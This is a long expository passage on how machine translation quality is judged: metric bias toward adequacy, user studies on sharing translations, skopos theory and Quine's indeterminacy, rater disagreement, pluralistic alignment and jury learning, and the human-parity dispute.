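Researchers choose metrics by checking how well they reproduce the human ranking of systems, and this check also favors adequacy. Suppose three systems average 1, 2 and 3 error points per segment for adequacy, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for fluency. Their totals are 1.6, 2.5 and 3.4. The ranking by total matches the ranking by adequacy and reverses the ranking by fluency, because the adequacy scores are further apart. A metric that measured only adequacy would reproduce the ranking by total perfectly. In the real test sets, the average variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Shayegh and colleagues trained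 a metric only on adequacy errors, and it came first of thirteen on one of their two measures of agreement.

Part of this lean comes from the raters, who may treat errors of meaning as more serious. The rest comes from which systems are in the competition, and that has nothing to do with anyone's purpose. To reduce the second part, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems out of the existing translations, so that fluency varied more. CometKiwi 22 XXL then fell from first place to seventh on the simpler measure of agreement, but another metric of its kind, trained only on adequacy errors, rose to first.

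Shayegh and colleagues take no position on whether to correct the lean. In a follow-up, *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) argue that nobody can say which balance is unbiased, because nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like. They propose that evaluators choose the balance openly. They define it as β, the variance of the adequacy scores divided by the sum of the adequacy and fluency variances. The averages above give a β of 0.36 ÷ 0.48, or 0.75. An evaluator picks a target β, and an algorithm weights the real systems to reach it, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. Someone choosing a metric for contracts could set β high, and someone choosing one for novels could set it lower, within the range the available systems allow.

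### Sharing a translation one cannot read

If purpose is the standard, an evaluator can also test whether people make good decisions with a translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine that they wanted to pass on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed checking by a bilingual person. Ten of the translations were safe to share and ten were not. After deciding alone, participants saw feedback and decided again. Each participant saw only one of four kinds of feedback.

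| Feedback | What participants saw | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | The Spanish, with suspect words coloured by severity | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation | A short assessment of the translation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Backtranslation | The Spanish, translated back into English by Google Translate | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Question table | Questions about the guidance, with answers from the original beside answers from the backtranslation | 76.5% | 7.8% |

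Guessing would give 50 per cent. Every kind of feedback except the highlights significantly improved participants' decisions. The question table did significantly better than the highlights and the explanations, but its lead over backtranslation could be due to chance, since each group had only about eighteen people.

The two more successful methods let participants compare English with English. If the Spanish told people to isolate for four days instead of fourteen, the table would show two different answers to the question "How long should people isolate?" Highlights on Spanish words are of little use to someone who can't read them. Participants rated the explanations and the question table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although the explanations led them to abandon correct decisions more often than any other method did.

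In most groups, participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones, but for health advice it is more important to recognise the bad ones. The results may not apply to ordinary mistakes, because the bad translations contained errors that researchers had inserted.

Ki and colleagues still needed judges after fixing the purpose. They took their answer key from five bilingual annotators, who labelled 40 translations as safe to share or not. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiment used 20 sentences on which agreement was high. All five annotators knew the purpose was to inform a neighbour safely, but they still differed about how much error was safe.

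### Whose purpose counts

The participants in that experiment were deciding for somebody else. The neighbour might have preferred a flawed translation today to a checked one next week, and the health agency that wrote the guidance might have wanted nobody to share an unchecked translation at all. The main objection to skopos theory is that an author, a client and a reader can want different things from the same translation, so anyone who judges a translation by its purpose must still decide whose purpose to serve.

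Groups of people who use machine translation do seem to want different things from it. Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected 79,286 posts and comments about machine translation from Reddit, Facebook, Bluesky and Mastodon, dating from 2019 to 2025. A language model sorted them into four communities: AI developers, language learners, companies that sell language services, and professional translators. Wang and colleagues found that all four talk about quality, efficiency and reliability but tend to mean different things by them:

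| Topic | Developers | The other three communities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | How well the model performs | Context, terminology and register |
| Efficiency | Computing cost and speed | Time saved when correcting machine output |
| Reliability | Invented content, factual errors and outages | Confidence in using the tool, human checking and accountability |

Translators and learners also differed in their attitudes. Among translators' posts about systems based on large language models, negative ones outnumbered positive ones by about 26 percentage points, while among learners' posts, positive ones led by about 30 points. Both groups could be right about the same system, since a learner may want to hold a conversation while a translator may have to take responsibility for a translated contract.

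This evidence covers what people post, which may differ from what they need. The model assigned the right community to 82 per cent of posts in a checked sample, but to only 73 per cent of those from Facebook, which supplied most of the material. The figure for translators is based on just 211 posts. Developers also discuss nuance, register and human review, so the contrast in the table is less sharp than it looks.

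Theorists in Vermeer's tradition, known as functionalists, have two replies to the objection. Vermeer's was that a purpose is more than a client's wish. The translator is an expert who negotiates the commission, explains what a text can and can't do for its readers, and may turn the work down. This helps less when the client wants to mislead the readers than when the client hasn't thought about them.

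Suppose a manufacturer wants the warning "may be fatal if swallowed" on a pesticide translated into Spanish as "puede causar molestias" ("may cause discomfort"). The translation would serve its commissioned purpose of selling more pesticide, so it would count as good under the simplest form of skopos theory. The German translation scholar Christiane Nord, who accepts most of the theory, added a requirement of loyalty to rule out such cases. Loyalty is a responsibility to the author, the client and the readers, whereas fidelity is a relation between two texts. A loyal translator may pursue only purposes compatible with what the author intended, and must tell readers when a translation departs from what they expect of one. People who buy the pesticide expect the Spanish label to give the same warning as the English one, so the translator has to refuse the manufacturer's request.

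Nord's loyalty requirement deals well with deception, but many conflicts of purpose involve none. The author of the Havana novel may want "guagua" because Cubans say it, while the publisher wants "autobús" because most buyers will be in Mexico and Spain. Either word fits the story. Loyalty requires the translator to take both people seriously and to be open about the choice, but it doesn't determine which word to print. In practice, the choice often depends on the contract or on which party is stronger.

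Machine translation usually happens without the negotiation, and when a program scores translations, the people who wrote its instructions or chose its training data set the purpose it applies. At WMT26, the organisers set it. If they asked for an informal tone, a formal translation counted as wrong, even if the person who wrote the original post would have preferred it.

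## The view that competent judges may rightly differ

People who agree on a translation's purpose can still disagree about how good it is, as the annotators did over the COVID-19 guidance. Under any of the standards described so far, when two annotators disagreed, at least one must have been wrong. Some philosophers and many researchers think instead that two competent judges can differ without either making a mistake.

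### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took this view furthest. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. Once she has worked out the local words for "yes" and "no", she can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The man says yes when she asks about another rabbit and no when she asks about an owl.

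A second linguist guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. Every test that supports the first guess also supports this one, because wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, since nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at part of it. The first linguist could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether the two are the same gavagai. But she would first have to translate the local word for "same", and her rival can translate it as "belongs to the same animal as", so both linguists would predict the same answers.

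Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do and still conflict. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he thought there was no fact about which manual was right. Each manual works by itself, but a translator can't mix them. Suppose a local sentence containing "gavagai" comes out as "There is one rabbit here" in the first manual and "There are the parts of one rabbit here" in the second. Someone who translated the counting words using the first manual and "gavagai" using the second would get "There is one rabbit part here", which is false because a rabbit has more than one part.

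A strong reply is that Quine left out something that matters to meaning. Dolan (1967) argued that people learning a language are most likely guided by evidence that Quine's criteria ignore. David Lewis later proposed that some things are more natural candidates than others for a word to stand for. On his view, if two interpretations fit the speakers' behaviour equally well, the more natural one is correct. A rabbit moves, feeds and dies as a unit, so "gavagai" means "rabbit". Quine could answer that linguists choose "rabbit" for their own convenience, which is not a fact about what the man meant. The two sides disagree about whether naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct or just makes a translation manual easier to write.

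### Several right translations and many wrong ones

An evaluator can leave that dispute open, because Quine's evidence already rules out many translations. The man said no to the owl, so "gavagai" doesn't mean "owl". Spanish speakers at a bus stop would say no if asked whether "el tren" was late, so "tren" is a wrong translation of "bus" even by Quine's standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high.

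Most people who defend disagreement between raters are making a weaker claim than Quine's. They think a sentence can have several acceptable translations, although many others are wrong. "El autobús llega tarde" and "El autobús viene con retraso" are both good translations of "The bus is late", and they are true in the same circumstances. Quine's rival translations, by contrast, may differ in whether they are true, as Darmstadter notes in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*. Someone who holds the weaker claim needs to believe that "The bus is late" has a definite meaning, since that meaning is their reason for rejecting a translation that uses "tren" (train).

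On this view, one rater may prefer "llega tarde" because it is shorter and another may prefer "viene con retraso" because it sounds more official, and neither has made a mistake. The same goes for a Cuban who accepts "guagua" and a Chilean who doesn't, if nobody has said who the readers are.

### Keeping the ratings separate

Researchers who train language programs call this kind of disagreement human label variation, a term that the computational linguist Barbara Plank introduced in 2022. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, define it as legitimate disagreement between people who label data, as distinct from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. They want researchers to preserve the variation as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German) because it reflects the diversity of people's values, whether or not it also makes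 programs more accurate.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it followed that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said it followed, 17 said the statement left the matter open, and one saw a contradiction. The researchers attribute the split to different views of how "electronics" relates to "technological advances". A majority label would record only that the conclusion follows.

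They ask researchers to change several habits:

- Choose raters as a survey researcher would, by defining the target population and setting quotas for the groups within it.
- Publish every rater's answers, with some information about the rater, instead of only the average or the majority's choice.
- Collect several kinds of judgement, such as scores as well as choices between two outputs.
- Train models to predict how people's answers will be distributed instead of predicting one label.

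Separate ratings matter because the same average can come from different answers. Suppose ten raters compare "llega tarde" with "viene con retraso" and all call them equally good. Ten others compare "guagua" with "camión", and five prefer each. Both averages show a tie, but nobody in the first group minds which phrase the translator uses, while either noun will disappoint half of the second group. Xu and colleagues count the first case as shared indifference and only the second as variation.

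A metric that predicted a distribution of ratings instead of the average would preserve the difference. If raters split evenly between 0 and 5 error points for the "guagua" sentence, a metric trained on their separate ratings could predict an even chance of each. A developer would then see that readers disagree about the word.

It is less clear how well such training works. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested it on social media posts that three raters had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority labels correctly labelled 80 per cent of the posts on which the raters had agreed and 58 per cent of those on which they hadn't. Training on the proportions of raters who chose each label made almost no difference. A third model, which learned to predict individual raters' labels and averaged its predictions, got only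 55 per cent of the contested posts right. However, the paper appears to treat the majority's label as the right answer even for contested posts, so a model that captured the minority's view would get no credit for it. When the third model was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 50 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the first model. A developer could use that lower confidence to decide which posts a person should check.

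### An experiment in Malaysia

Choosing a single winner can discard answers that most raters accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. One good answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent. Another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Training a model towards only the more popular answer discards the other.

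In Chua and colleagues' definitions, each rater marks each answer y to a question x as acceptable or not, and A(x, y) is the share of raters who accept it. The usual procedure keeps y*, the answer with the largest share. V(x) is the set of answers that are acceptable from some legitimate cultural, historical, linguistic, regional or ethical point of view, however many raters hold that view. Chua and colleagues call replacing V(x) with y* "Preference-Validity Compression". If V(x) has two or more members, keeping one answer leaves out at least one valid answer.

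The share of raters who accept a minority translation doesn't show whether it is valid. Suppose one rater in three accepts "guagua" for "bus" because she is Cuban, and one in three accepts "tren" because he misread the source. A(x, y), the share of raters who accept y as a translation of x, is one third for both words.

In the experiment, 20 Malaysians of different ages and ethnic backgrounds judged language models' answers to 107 questions on subjects such as language, religion and privacy. Three randomly assigned participants judged the three answers to each question. They could accept all, some or none, and gave a short reason for each decision. Chua and colleagues call one person's judgement of the answers to one question a preference event, so there were 321 in all.

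For 85 of the 107 questions, or 79 per cent, at least two of the three answers had the support of two or more participants. Counting only winners also made the answers in position A look much more popular than the rest:

| Position of answer | Questions on which it won | Questions on which most participants accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

Part of A's lead may come from the arbitrary rule the researchers used to pick a winner on the 44 questions where two or more answers tied for first place.

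The figure of 79 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a given answer would have had about a 72 per cent chance (3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³) of being accepted by at least two of three people. At least two of the three answers would then have met that threshold for about 80 per cent of the questions. The result therefore doesn't show that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable.

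The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed the national language's status against the way businesses communicate. Those two valued it for explaining that tension, which is a sensible reason, but a single-winner rule would have discarded the answer.

These were answers to questions about values, and translations can vary less because they must keep the meaning of a source text. The lesson about how to collect judgements applies to translation more easily. A rater who has to choose between two translations must pick a winner even if both are excellent. WMT26's contrastive ESA avoids this by letting raters give several translations a score of 100.

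### What a model could do about disagreement

Even if researchers keep every rating, a translation program still has to choose what to output. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a language model could respect people's differences. One of them, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The table shows how each approach would handle "The bus is late" if half the readers said "autobús", 30 per cent said "camión" and 20 per cent said "guagua".

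| Form of pluralism | What the model would write | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All the reasonable translations, or a summary of them | Which translations are reasonable |
| Steerable | "Guagua" for a Cuban, "camión" for a Mexican | Which groups and preferences the model should adapt to |
| Distributional | "Autobús" five times in ten, "camión" three times and "guagua" twice | Whose usage the model should match |

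A list of reasonable translations is useful to a language learner, or to a professional who wants to choose from it, but not to a passenger reading a timetable who only wants to know when the bus leaves. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give answers of this kind.

Steering suits translation better, because many translations have a known audience. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls adapting models to particular cultures a popular use of steering. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an evaluator has to check that the model has adapted correctly, not just that its output has changed. A model that switches from "autobús" to "camión", a Mexican usage, when asked for Cuban Spanish has followed the request badly. Sorensen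 and colleagues also warn that broad categories can turn into stereotypes. For example, a Cuban who edits a magazine in Madrid may well want "autobús".

Matching the population's proportions is a sensible aim for an automatic metric, whose user wants to know how many readers would object to a translation. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for similar jobs, such as trying out a survey before giving it to people. It would be a strange way to translate, though, because a Chilean would have a one in five chance of reading that a baby was late, and a common mistake would appear as often as people make it.

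### Choosing a simulated jury

A developer who has kept the ratings separate can decide afterwards whose should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for doing this. Their task was to detect toxic comments on social media, and their data contained 107,620 comments, each with scores from five people. The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their gender, race and politics. The method would work in much the same way for translations:

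1. A model learns to predict the score that each individual rater would give a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like.
2. The developer describes a jury, for example twelve seats with six for women and six for men.
3. The program fills the seats at random with raters who fit the description, averages their predicted scores, and repeats this many times with different raters.
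4. The program takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicted one score for everybody. A version given the raters' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81. Members of the same group therefore differ a good deal, and a system that treated all Cubans as one rater would not capture those differences.

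To see how much the jury matters, suppose the model predicts that every Cuban would give "La guagua viene con retraso" 96 points out of 100 and every Chilean 36. A jury of nine Cubans and three Chileans would give it an average of (9 × 96 + 3 × 36) ÷ 12, or 81. Three Cubans and nine Chileans would give it 51. Gordon and colleagues' system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. If the pass mark is 66, the sentence passes with the first jury, and four of the Cubans would have to be replaced by Chileans for it to fail.

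The developer also has to choose how to combine the jurors' scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that runs from the plain average to the score of the least satisfied juror. Suppose all twelve jurors would give the same sentence 80 points if it used "autobús". With nine Cubans on the jury, "guagua" would win by 81 to 80 on the average but lose by 80 to 36 on the lowest score.

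Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The people who had labelled the original data were 74 per cent White. On average, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries, and these juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. A program trained in the usual way also has a jury, made up of whoever labelled its data. Gordon and colleagues think developers have a responsibility to choose the jury openly.

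Even an openly chosen jury can be a bad choice. A company could try different juries until one ranked its own translation system first. Outsiders could object if the company published the jury's make-up, but to test a different jury they would also need the individual ratings, the raters' backgrounds and plenty of raters. Kanojia and colleagues' figures for WMT26 work out at about 24 annotators per language pair, which leaves few people for a jury of, say, Chilean lawyers.

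### One text, plain errors and competent judges

A timetable has room for only one word for a bus, so its translator has to choose one even when several are acceptable. That choice doesn't show that the other words were wrong. Xu and colleagues compare such cases to a court, which issues one binding ruling but records the opinions of judges who disagreed. A translator can similarly deliver one text and send the client a note about the alternatives, but the passenger sees only the chosen word. The view is therefore more useful for scoring translations than for writing them, since an evaluator can keep the judges' scores separate until someone has to pick a translation system.

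A more serious worry is that respect for disagreement could protect plain errors. In the earlier example, nine lay raters accepted "consideración" as the legal term and two lawyers rejected it. A published distribution would show 82 per cent acceptance, and a developer might suppose that the lawyers merely had different tastes. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it, so "consideración" would probably qualify through its popularity. They allow developers to add restrictions, but someone then has to know that the word is wrong. Chua and colleagues require a legitimate point of view, which excludes the mistake in principle, but in their experiment they had to rely on majority support and participants' reasons as signs of legitimacy.

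Defenders can reply that they only want to protect competent judgements, and that the lay raters didn't know the legal sense of "consideration". Most of those raters would presumably accept a lawyer's correction, as Burge's patient accepted his doctor's, whereas a Cuban would go on saying "guagua". But an evaluator can find out whether raters would accept a correction only by talking to them. Xu and colleagues concede that errors in ratings already collected remain hard to tell from real variation, even when raters have written down their reasons.

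Someone also has to decide who is competent. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of communities targeted by hateful posts help label those posts, but admit that this leaves open who legitimately represents a community. Xu and colleagues advise sampling raters like survey respondents, which requires a target population, and the right population depends on the text. For a bus timetable, it might be everyone who takes the bus, and for a contract, the lawyers and judges who would apply it.

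A developer who accepts this view still needs one of the earlier standards to choose the judges. The view does give a reason to keep those judges' differences, since averaging the judgments of even a well-chosen group can produce a result that none of its members would defend.

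## Whether disagreement between raters shows mistakes or different standards

Keeping raters' disagreements makes sense only if most of them aren't mistakes. Two raters can disagree because one made a slip, such as misreading "bus" as "train", or didn't know enough, like the lay readers who accepted "consideración". They can also differ in taste, as over "llega tarde" and "viene con retraso", or in the standard they apply, as a Cuban and a Chilean do with "guagua".

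Mistakes and different standards can lead to the same scores, so researchers have compared raters with different training, given raters more context or more time, and asked them to judge the same translation twice. Much of this work began with a dispute over whether machines could translate as well as human translators.

### The dispute over human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a machine's translations and their scores for human translations of the same texts. Careless rating makes this test easier to pass, because random errors in the scores can hide a real difference.

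Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, raised three objections to Hassan and colleagues' evaluation. Hassan and colleagues used bilingual crowd workers and gave no details of their linguistic expertise. The workers judged single sentences in random order, so they couldn't see whether a translation fitted the rest of the article. Half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English, which tend to be simpler than original text and so easier for a machine to translate.

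Toral and colleagues distrusted crowd workers partly because of a 2017 study by Sheila Castilho and colleagues, which covered 11 languages. Crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores for adequacy and fluency than professionals did, and changed very little when correcting the translations. Castilho and colleagues argued that people without translation training overlook subtle errors and tend to accept a sentence that is hard to correct. A crowd worker could also give a high score after noticing an awkward phrase and considering it good enough, which would be a difference of standard.

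To test the objections, Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology to rank three translations of each sentence: a human one, Microsoft's and Google's. The raters read each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after. Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that works much like chess ratings, in which beating a strong rival earns more than beating a weak one. For the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the scores were:

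| Raters | Human | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

The professionals significantly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's, but the researchers did not. Microsoft's system scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the human translator on the sentences originally written in English.

The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did. Toral and colleagues measured this with kappa, which is (A − E) ÷ (1 − E), where A is the share of judgements on which two raters agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on half of their judgements and chance would produce a third, kappa is 0.25. Kappa was 0.254 for the two professionals and 0.130 for the researchers.

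This pattern suggests that the researchers made more mistakes than the professionals. Mistakes reduce agreement and shrink the gap between good and bad translations in the rankings, and the researchers' rankings show both effects. If the researchers had shared a standard of their own, they should have agreed with one another about as well as the professionals did. But each researcher might have had a different standard, and there were only five raters, one of whom judged just 18 of the 49 articles.

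Even professional translators miss errors when they can't see the context that reveals them. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professional translators whether Microsoft's translation or a human one better preserved the meaning. On isolated sentences, they chose the machine 49.5 per cent of the time and the human 41.4 per cent, not a significant difference. On whole articles, they chose the machine 37 per cent of the time and the human 52 per cent, a significant difference. In one article, the machine translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence may not realise that anything is wrong.

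Professionals who rated without context therefore reached much the same verdict as Microsoft's crowd workers. Seeing the whole article presumably gave the professionals more evidence without changing their standard, so at least some of the dispute about parity came from differences in what the raters could see.

Differences in training had less consistent effects in a later study. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, re-examined three claims from WMT's 2019 competition, using professional translators and other people with an advanced knowledge of the source language:

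- From English into German, neither group significantly preferred the human or the machine, so parity stood. Leaving out ties, one translator chose the human version 54.7 per cent of the time, while the other chose the machine's 51.5 per cent of the time.
- From English into Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation.
- From German into English, both translators preferred one of two human translations to the machine's, by 46 to 34 per cent and by 57 to 35. The only non-translator preferred the machine's by 66 to 19.

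Carelessness can't easily explain that last result, because random choices would have moved the non-translator towards an even split. The same person also preferred the second human translation to the one the translators liked, and the second was worded more like the machine's. This looks like a consistent preference, but the choices alone don't show the reason for it. It could have been a taste for certain wording, a different idea of a good news translation, or a habit of overlooking the same errors. One person also can't represent all non-translators.

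### Four rankings of the same translations

In a much larger comparison, Freitag and colleagues had new groups of raters use three other methods to judge translations that WMT had evaluated in 2020. The translations covered 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English.

| Method | Raters | Number of raters | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT score, English–German | Researchers and translators | 100 | 0.47 |
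| Official WMT score, Chinese–English | Crowd workers | 115 | 0.86 |
| Score from 0 to 6 | Crowd workers | 276 (German), 70 (Chinese) | 1 |
| Score from 0 to 6 | Professionals | 6 per language pair | 3 |
| MQM | Other professionals | 6 per language pair | 3 |

The official figures are below one because WMT discarded ratings from people who failed its quality checks. For English into German, the methods ranked three human translations and seven machine translations as follows:

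| Translation | Official WMT score | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

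The two groups of professionals produced nearly the same ranking, although they were different people using different methods. They disagreed with WMT's crowd workers more sharply on Chinese into English. The crowd workers, who compared each translation with a reference instead of the Chinese source, ranked a professional human translation last of nine. Both groups of professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only the other human translation.

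For English into German, crowd workers and professionals scored the best human translation about equally, at 5.31 and 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. But crowd workers gave the worst machine translation 4.85, while professionals gave it 3.32. If crowd workers were generally more generous, they should have been more generous to the human translation too. The scores fit better with crowd workers missing errors, since a good translation has few to miss. They would also fit a lower standard, if crowd workers noticed the machine's errors but didn't mind them.

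Human-P, the hardest case to explain, is an existing human translation that linguists paraphrased as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but it ranked last on the official score. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source, and that professionals can see when a freer version is correct.

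That explanation doesn't fit their own account of who the raters were. Researchers and translators, not crowd workers, produced the official English–German scores. The actual crowd workers ranked the paraphrase fifth. Some of the official raters may well have liked literal translations, but crowd workers can't be the reason for the official scores.

Chance may also have played a part. The official standardised scores ran from 0.569 for the best translation to 0.299 for the paraphrase, but the translations ranked seventh to tenth were within 0.03 of one another. WMT's raters had judged different documents for different systems. A few lenient ratings could have lifted the paraphrase from tenth place to seventh, though probably not to the level of Human-A, which scored 0.446.

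If raters did penalise the paraphrase for straying from the English wording, they probably made a mistake. The texts were news articles, not police transcripts, and WMT's scores emphasised adequacy, so a correct paraphrase deserved a high score. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MQM protects such translations because a rater has to highlight an error and name its type before taking off points. However, the professionals who only gave a score, without marking errors, also ranked the paraphrase third.

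Freitag and colleagues treat the MQM scores as the best available standard and judge the other methods by how closely they match them. This assumes that professionals are right, so the comparison can't be used to answer the objection that experts certify one another. The professionals also didn't all apply the same standard. Each rater's average MQM score fell within about 20 per cent of the mean for English into German and 30 per cent for Chinese into English, where the most lenient rater gave 3.50 error points per segment and the harshest 6.27.

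Differences of that size are unlikely to be slips, because each rater judged between about 7,000 and 10,000 translated segments and slips should mostly have averaged out. Some raters were also strict only about certain kinds of error. One Chinese–English rater gave slightly fewer points than average for accuracy but nearly twice the average for fluency. In the German group, one rater often marked phrases as awkward, while another hardly used that category. These stable habits could reflect taste, different standards or different readings of the category names.

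### What raters find when they take longer

If raters disagree because some miss errors, qualified people with plenty of time should find many more errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested this on eight Russian translations of 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 competition. One translation was human and the others came from the top-rated systems. They recruited 13 professionals with degrees in linguistics or translation, who had passed editing tests and interviews.

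The professionals used a new method called RATE. They marked each error, gave it one of 11 categories, graded its severity from 1 to 5 and explained it in a comment. Then they gave accuracy and fluency separate scores from 0 to 100. A second group used almost the same ESA procedure as WMT's official raters. This group consisted of in-house evaluators who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but didn't need a degree or experience in translation.

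| | Official WMT raters | In-house evaluators | Professionals with RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors per translated segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per translated segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The professionals marked about seven times as many errors as the official raters and took 11 times as long. They marked 90 per cent of the errors that the official raters marked, whereas the official raters marked only 21 per cent of those the professionals marked. We would expect this if the official raters had missed many errors. If the two groups had instead applied different standards, each would have marked many things that the other considered acceptable.

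The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, because Popov and colleagues counted a segment as a complete match if the official raters had marked nothing in it. People who mark more text are also more likely to overlap with someone else's marks by chance. But fussiness about style can't easily explain the gap, because the professionals marked nearly eight times as many major errors as the official raters and gave only about 7 per cent of their marks the lowest severity, meant for negligible or arguable faults.

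The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because the professionals had better qualifications, more time, a different method and higher pay. The in-house evaluators' results narrow down the possible causes somewhat. These evaluators account for two thirds of the increase, from 0.65 errors to 3.34, although they used nearly the official method and did not need a qualification in translation. They also marked almost as many major errors as the professionals. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right raters may matter more than choosing the right method. But the in-house evaluators also had extra examples of errors in Russian and took four times as long as the official ones, and the extra time alone might explain much of the difference.

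The professionals found 65 per cent of the in-house evaluators' errors, and the in-house evaluators found 52 per cent of the professionals'. When Popov and colleagues had several in-house evaluators mark the same translations, one typically found 59 per cent of another's errors. A professional and an in-house evaluator therefore disagreed about as much as two in-house evaluators did. Even among people who take a few minutes over each translation, a lot of disagreement remains, and differences in qualifications don't seem to explain it.

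The closer reading also changed the answer about parity. The professionals scored two machine translations above the human one for accuracy, at 83.7 and 82.4 against 80.8. They scored the human translation highest for fluency, at 87.1 against 84.1 for the best machine. Two careful raters could therefore disagree about whether the machine had matched the human because one cared more about accuracy and the other about fluency.

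### How often two raters mark the same error

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, report how well people agree about where the errors are. They measure agreement with F1, which combines the proportion of the first rater's marks that the second also made and the proportion of the second's marks that the first also made. Suppose Ana marks four passages and Luis marks six, and three of their marks match. The proportions are 3/4 and 3/6, and F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.6. F1 is 1 when all the marks match and 0 when none do.

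On MQM data from WMT's 2023 competition, two human raters reached an F1 of only 0.51. That was with the most generous definition of a match, under which two marks count if they share a single character, even if the raters gave them different categories and severities. Agreement was lower on narrower questions:

| What the raters had to agree on | F1 |
|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 |
| An overlapping major error | 0.45 |
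| An overlapping mistranslation | 0.37 |
| An overlapping minor error | 0.33 |
| An overlapping awkward phrase | 0.19 |
| An overlapping grammar error | 0.18 |
| An overlapping term that doesn't suit the context | 0.07 |

Taste probably explains some of the disagreement over awkward phrases. It is a poor explanation for grammar, where agreement was just as low even though two trained speakers of a language should usually agree. Some raters probably missed grammar errors, which is easier to do in long segments, and most of these segments were long. Others may have marked the same words but chosen a different category.

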